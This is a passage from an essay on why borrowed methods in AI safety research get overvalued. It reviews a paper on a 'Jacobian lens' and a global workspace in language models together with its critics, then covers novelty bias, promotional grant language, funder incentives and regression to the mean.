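where h stands for the activations at that layer. J is a table showing how much a small change in each of them changes each activation at the last layer, averaged over many positions in a thousand prompts. W is the model's own table for turning the last layer's activations into a score for every word or part of a word it knows. High scores show which words the model is disposed to say, even if it never says them.

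The calculation also gives each word its own direction in activation space. Gurnee and colleagues define "J-space" as the activations that a few of these directions, usually no more than 25, can add up to. J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variation in a layer's activations.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". When they swapped the soccer direction for the rugby one, the model answered "Rugby". They then split the model's representation of each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held about 6–7% of the variation, and the rest. With both parts scaled to the same strength, swapping the J-space part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest.

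Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a result like this was to be expected, because they built the lens to find directions that affect what the model says. The results on reasoning are more surprising. When the model had to silently work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting, "nine" and then "seven" appeared in its J-space. When it was asked how many legs an animal has, replacing "ant" with "spider" in the J-space changed its answer from 6 to 8.

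The swaps also left some abilities unchanged. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while the model was reading a Spanish passage, it labeled the passage as French and gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, but kept writing in Spanish. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly on multi-step reasoning.

Unlike most early work on sparse autoencoders, the paper compares its tool with a simpler one, the logit lens, which leaves out J and applies W directly to the activations at a middle layer. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same structure but is somewhat less reliable, especially in earlier layers.

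### What the name adds

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on a draft and published their responses as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In one response, Neel Nanda says he is convinced that models store the intermediate results of their reasoning in a kind of working memory, and that the Jacobian lens gives a useful but imperfect view of it. His team reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. He takes no strong position on whether this memory resembles a global workspace, which he considers the paper's least interesting claim.

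Patrick Butlin and three colleagues, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, distinguish three things the evidence might show:

- A privileged set: the model can report and reason with some of its representations, and not with others.
- A privileged stream: these representations also form a unified whole, with shared mechanisms that control what enters and what effects it has.
- A workspace in the theory's sense: the stream also connects specialised modules and sends the same information to all of them.

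Butlin and colleagues find the evidence strong for the first and suggestive for the second. They don't object to the term "global workspace", but they note that Gurnee and colleagues' paper puts little emphasis on modules or on broadcasting to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues also write that they don't claim to have found the full architecture the theory ascribes to the brain. A language model has no obviously separate input systems, and information moves through its layers in one direction, whereas the brain's workspace depends on signals travelling back and forth.

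The title has none of these qualifications, and the public summary goes further than the paper in at least one place. Anthropic writes in the summary that without its J-space Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", but in the paper the model only "struggles to perform more complex forms of internal reasoning". A reader who sees only the title and the summary could easily be more confident than the experiments justify.

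The name also had some benefits. Two of the commentators, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, developed the version of the theory that inspired the paper. They discussed drafts with the team and suggested tests that psychologists use to tell conscious from unconscious processing in people.

One of these tests checks whether someone can avoid an obvious response. The model read about a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country this implied or a different one. When the researchers removed the direction for the implied country from the earlier layers of the workspace, the model could still name that country, but it also gave it about five times as often as before when asked for a different one.

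Another test required the model to connect the first and last words of a sequence. In preliminary results, suppressing the J-space made this harder when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

The neuroscience in Weisberg's experiments was irrelevant by design, whereas here it led to useful experiments that might not have happened otherwise. But so far the results fit Nanda's plainer description, working memory, about as well as they fit a global workspace, because a model would need some kind of memory to connect distant words.

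### Criticism of the workspace claim

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel argues in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* that the paper reduces the theory to reportability, meaning how readily a model can put information into words. Scientists normally judge whether someone is conscious of something by asking them. If a theory also defines consciousness as the ability to report, its predictions and the evidence for them come from the same source and can never disagree, which Hoel thinks makes the theory unfalsifiable. He also thinks the other properties of the J-space mostly accompany reportability, since a model could hardly report its conclusions without using the same information to reason.

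That last step is the weakest. A model could have calculated with one set of directions and translated the result into words only at the end. Nanda finds it surprising that directions tied to the vocabulary reveal intermediate steps at all. The swap from "ant" to "spider" could therefore have failed, so its success is evidence of more than reportability.

His objection has more force against the claim that J-space directions have unusually wide effects inside the model. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026), published three months later, researchers worked out which directions the averaging favours. They show that the strength of the lens's response to a direction is

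size of effect × steadiness across later words × consistency across contexts,

where the last two factors lie between 0 and 1. Suppose one direction has an effect of size 5 but works differently in every context, so that its steadiness is 0.8 and its consistency is 0.1. Another has an effect of size 2, with a steadiness of 0.8 and a consistency of 0.9. The lens gives the first a strength of 0.4 and the second 1.44. It therefore prefers directions that do the same thing everywhere, which are the ones that many parts of a model could be expected to use. Ostrow and colleagues say that they are agnostic about whether the result is a global workspace.

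Researchers also disagreed about what the lens measures. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, treat its readings as predictions of a few concepts that the model may soon express. Ostrow and colleagues object that the argument relies on normally distributed activations, which real models don't have. The name was therefore in use before researchers had agreed on a theory of the tool.

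Another dispute is over whether a model's layers divide sharply into three regions. Gurnee and colleagues found three in Sonnet 4.5: early layers with little readable content, a workspace in the middle, and final layers that choose the next word. They admit that their boundary between the last two was "somewhat post-hoc". Hoel cites an early analysis by someone else, based on Anthropic's code, that found no sharp three-way division in a range of open models. He warns against relying too heavily on that analysis.

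*Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a broad difference between early and late layers in an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, even with the lens fitted to a single prompt. This is evidence of some structure, but not of the three regions. Together with Nanda's replication, the result suggests that the effects of swapping concepts carry over to other models better than the map of layers does.

The theory also predicts ignition, a sudden all-or-nothing entry into the workspace. Dehaene and Naccache initially thought the paper hadn't shown this. Later analyses found that the early layers keep both readings of an ambiguous text, while the J-space quickly settles on one. Hoel replies that any model must commit to an interpretation at some point. Dehaene and Naccache propose a better test in which a model is shown the same image at gradually increasing contrast, to see whether the J-space switches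 on abruptly while earlier layers respond smoothly.

It is also hard to show that other parts of a model use what is in a workspace. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (He and Wu, 2026) illustrates the problem with two communicating modules, one that stores who is holding a football and another that stores where everyone is. When the network correctly says where the football is, the first module may have sent the holder's name for the second to look up, or it may have sent the finished answer for the second to pass on. Cutting the channel between them makes the network fail in both cases, so the failure doesn't show which one happened.

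He and Wu test whether the second module passes on a finished answer or looks the answer up by replacing the message it receives with one from another story. In the original story, Jeff has the ball and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. In the other, Bill has the ball and is in the kitchen. The output is "room" if the second module ignores the new message, "kitchen" if it passes on a finished answer, and "hospital" if it looks up Bill in its own memory. In small language models built around a workspace, the output was the equivalent of "hospital" in 97% of cases. Two other models differed only in their training data. One passed on answers and the other looked them up, but cutting the channel had the same effect on both. So suppressing a workspace and measuring the drop in performance, as Gurnee and colleagues did, can't settle how a model uses it. Their swaps of intermediate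 concepts are better evidence, because "spider" isn't itself an answer to a question about the number of legs.

### Did prestige raise confidence in the workspace?

Other researchers have been fairly cautious about the workspace claim. In January 2026, before the paper came out, *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems* (2026) proposed six markers of a workspace and found at most partial evidence of them in language models without added tools. In October, a table in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still listed whether such models have a global workspace as "Debated".

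Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness that interpretability research has found in language models. But they remain very uncertain whether the models have subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on the question.

The paper therefore shows a gap between its title and its evidence, but not that the gap changed what researchers believe. An experiment like Weisberg's could test this. Each AI researcher would read one of four summaries, which would describe either strong or weak evidence and call the discovery either a "global workspace" or "shared intermediate variables". If "global workspace" raised ratings mainly when the evidence was weak, the name would be making faults harder to notice, as the remarks about the brain did. If neuroscientists gave similar ratings under both names but AI researchers didn't, that would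 point more specifically to the prestige of an unfamiliar discipline.

### Old in one field and new in another

Novelty is a less promising explanation, because new ideas often start at a disadvantage. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a grant competition at a research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals. Across 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs, reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

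Published papers show a similar delay. In *Bias Against Novelty in Science* (2017), Wang, Veugelers and Stephan studied research articles from 2001 in every discipline. They counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, giving more weight to distant combinations. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to eventually rank among the most cited 1%, but less likely to rank there in the first few years.

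A borrowed method could escape this penalty because it is old in its home discipline. A reviewer who hesitates to fund an untested idea may be reassured that statisticians have used the method for forty years. The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues provides some indirect support for this, because reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise. An AI researcher may therefore judge a method from statistics more generously than a statistician would, because the statistician can see more of its problems.

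A small amount of novelty also seems to help papers get cited. In 2013, Uzzi and colleagues analysed 17.9 million papers and found that those which drew mostly on very conventional combinations of sources, with a few unusual ones, were twice as likely to be highly cited. A paper that applies a foreign technique to a familiar AI problem could fit this description.

However, Wang and colleagues' measure would count many borrowed methods as novel because their papers cite journals from two distant fields. On that basis, AI researchers should have been slow to accept sparse autoencoders, but these became popular within about a year. AI safety may move faster than the sciences in these studies because its researchers share results online, where a striking demonstration can attract attention before formal review.

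None of these studies compared borrowed methods with ones developed within AI safety. A researcher could do so by giving reviewers the same AI safety proposal and describing its method as either newly invented or long established in statistics. Reviewers would score the proposal and estimate its chance of success. If the second description raised their estimates more than the method's actual record in statistics justified, then being established in another field would contribute to overvaluation. For now, the evidence shows only that novelty by itself is an unlikely cause of overvaluation.

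### What funders reward

People who need grants have a reason to sound confident, and their language has become more promotional. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022) tracked 139 promotional adjectives, such as "novel" and "innovative", in the abstracts of successful applications to the US National Institutes of Health between 1985 and 2020, and found that nearly all had become more common. But the study included only successful applications, so it can't show whether such words help win grants.

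In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues compared funded and rejected applications to the National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation. A higher share of promotional language was associated with up to twice the probability of funding, as well as with more innovative proposals and more citations for the resulting papers. Some applicants may therefore use stronger words because they have better ideas. Neither study looked specifically at AI safety.

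AI safety funders state what they want to support. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical research in 21 areas. These included "new moonshots for aligning superintelligence", which invites ambitious proposals, and benchmarks for interpretability, which could expose weak ones. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project invited proposals from fields including complexity theory, economics and cognitive science. ARIA's 2026 cybersecurity competition requires explicit assumptions, which leaves less room for bold claims.

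These calls show that researchers have an incentive to bring in methods from other disciplines and, in some cases, to propose ambitious work. They don't show that any applicant exaggerated or that any funder believed an exaggeration. Saphra and Wiegreffe's remark about funders and interpretability is informed testimony, but it isn't a measurement. We can therefore only infer how funding affects confidence in a particular method.

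This could happen even if funders aren't gullible. Suppose applicants typically claim a 20% chance of success for projects whose real chance is 5%. An experienced funder learns to divide their claims by four. If an applicant honestly claims 5%, the funder reads it as 1.25%, and the applicant loses to people who exaggerate. Applicants therefore have a reason to keep exaggerating, even though the funder's estimates are accurate on average. But students and journalists who read the same claims don't know to divide them by four.

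Funders also have a good case for supporting many projects that will probably fail. In *Hits-based Giving* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, wrote that the organization would consider work with a more than 90% chance of failing if the potential benefits were large enough. Twenty independent bets with a 5% chance each, as in the opening section's example, have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. A funder who demanded strong evidence in advance would miss most of these successes, because such evidence usually comes from the kind of work the grant pays for.

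This argument depends on the projects being independent. If all twenty are variations on one borrowed method and the underlying idea has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that any of them succeeds is at most 5%. Fashion therefore weakens the case for long shots when it draws projects to the same idea. A funder can reduce this problem by spreading grants across different ideas, and can reduce exaggeration by recording the odds that applicants state and checking them later.

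### How luck can produce a peak and a fall

Even if prestige, novelty and funding had no influence, the most exciting methods would still tend to disappoint because of regression to the mean. The result of a first test reflects both a method's true value and some error, such as an unusually easy dataset or a lucky choice of settings. The methods with the best results are usually good, but they have usually been lucky too. They are usually less lucky in a second test, so their average result falls even though their quality hasn't changed.

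Suppose researchers borrow many methods whose true values are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first test of each method has an independent, normally distributed error, also with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The test results then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The top 5% of a normal distribution averages 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, so the 5% of methods that score highest average 2.06 × 1.41, or about 2.9, in the first test. Half of the variance in the results comes from differences in true value, so the true values of these methods average half of 2.9, or about 1.5.

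If the errors are twice as large as the true differences, the results have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24, and only a fifth of the variance comes from the true differences.

| Standard deviation of the errors | Top 5% in the first test | Their true average | Expected average in a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 4.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The methods chosen from the noisier tests look much better at first but are worse. This matters for borrowed methods because their first tests are often small and nobody yet knows which details affect the results in the new field.

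Early scores also overstate the best method by more when more methods are tried. When the errors have a standard deviation of 1, the top scorer among 5 methods averages about 1.6 in its first test and has a true value of about 0.8. The top scorer among 100 averages about 3.5 and has a true value of about 1.8, so the expected drop is more than twice as large. As a field grows and tries more imported methods, its most celebrated one should therefore disappoint by more, even if its researchers are just as careful as before.

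Nobody in this example misreported a result or favoured a method. Someone who took the score of 2.9 as the methods' true average would still have overvalued them, but a reader who knew how noisy the tests were could have halved the score and avoided later disappointment. Luck in the first test therefore explains why measured performance peaks and falls, but it explains a fall in confidence only if people fail to allow for that luck.

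The best way to distinguish luck from hype is to retest the methods that did badly as well as the ones that became famous. If luck is the whole explanation, the bottom 5% should improve from −2.9 to −1.5, just as the top 5% fall from 2.9 to 1.5. Hype would not explain an improvement in ignored methods. If the cause is luck, results should also fall more after small, noisy tests than after large ones, and they should drop only once, with no later recovery unless something else, such as adaptation, causes it.

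Luck in a method's first test can't explain why researchers would describe the method more favourably than that test justified. It also can't explain a gain that disappears on the same data when the baseline improves, as some gains from sparse autoencoders did.

Luck and bias may both inflate first results, and the size of the fall on retesting could separate them. Suppose five famous methods average 2.9 at first and 0.5 when researchers retest them, although luck alone predicts a retest average of 1.5. Bias in the first tests might explain the extra drop of 1.0. With only five methods, though, the retest average has a standard error of about 0.55, so that gap would be suggestive at best. With twenty methods the standard error would be about 0.27, and the same gap would be hard to attribute to chance. Researchers rarely publish a first test that went badly, so anyone making this comparison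 would have to look for the neglected methods in grant reports and abandoned projects.
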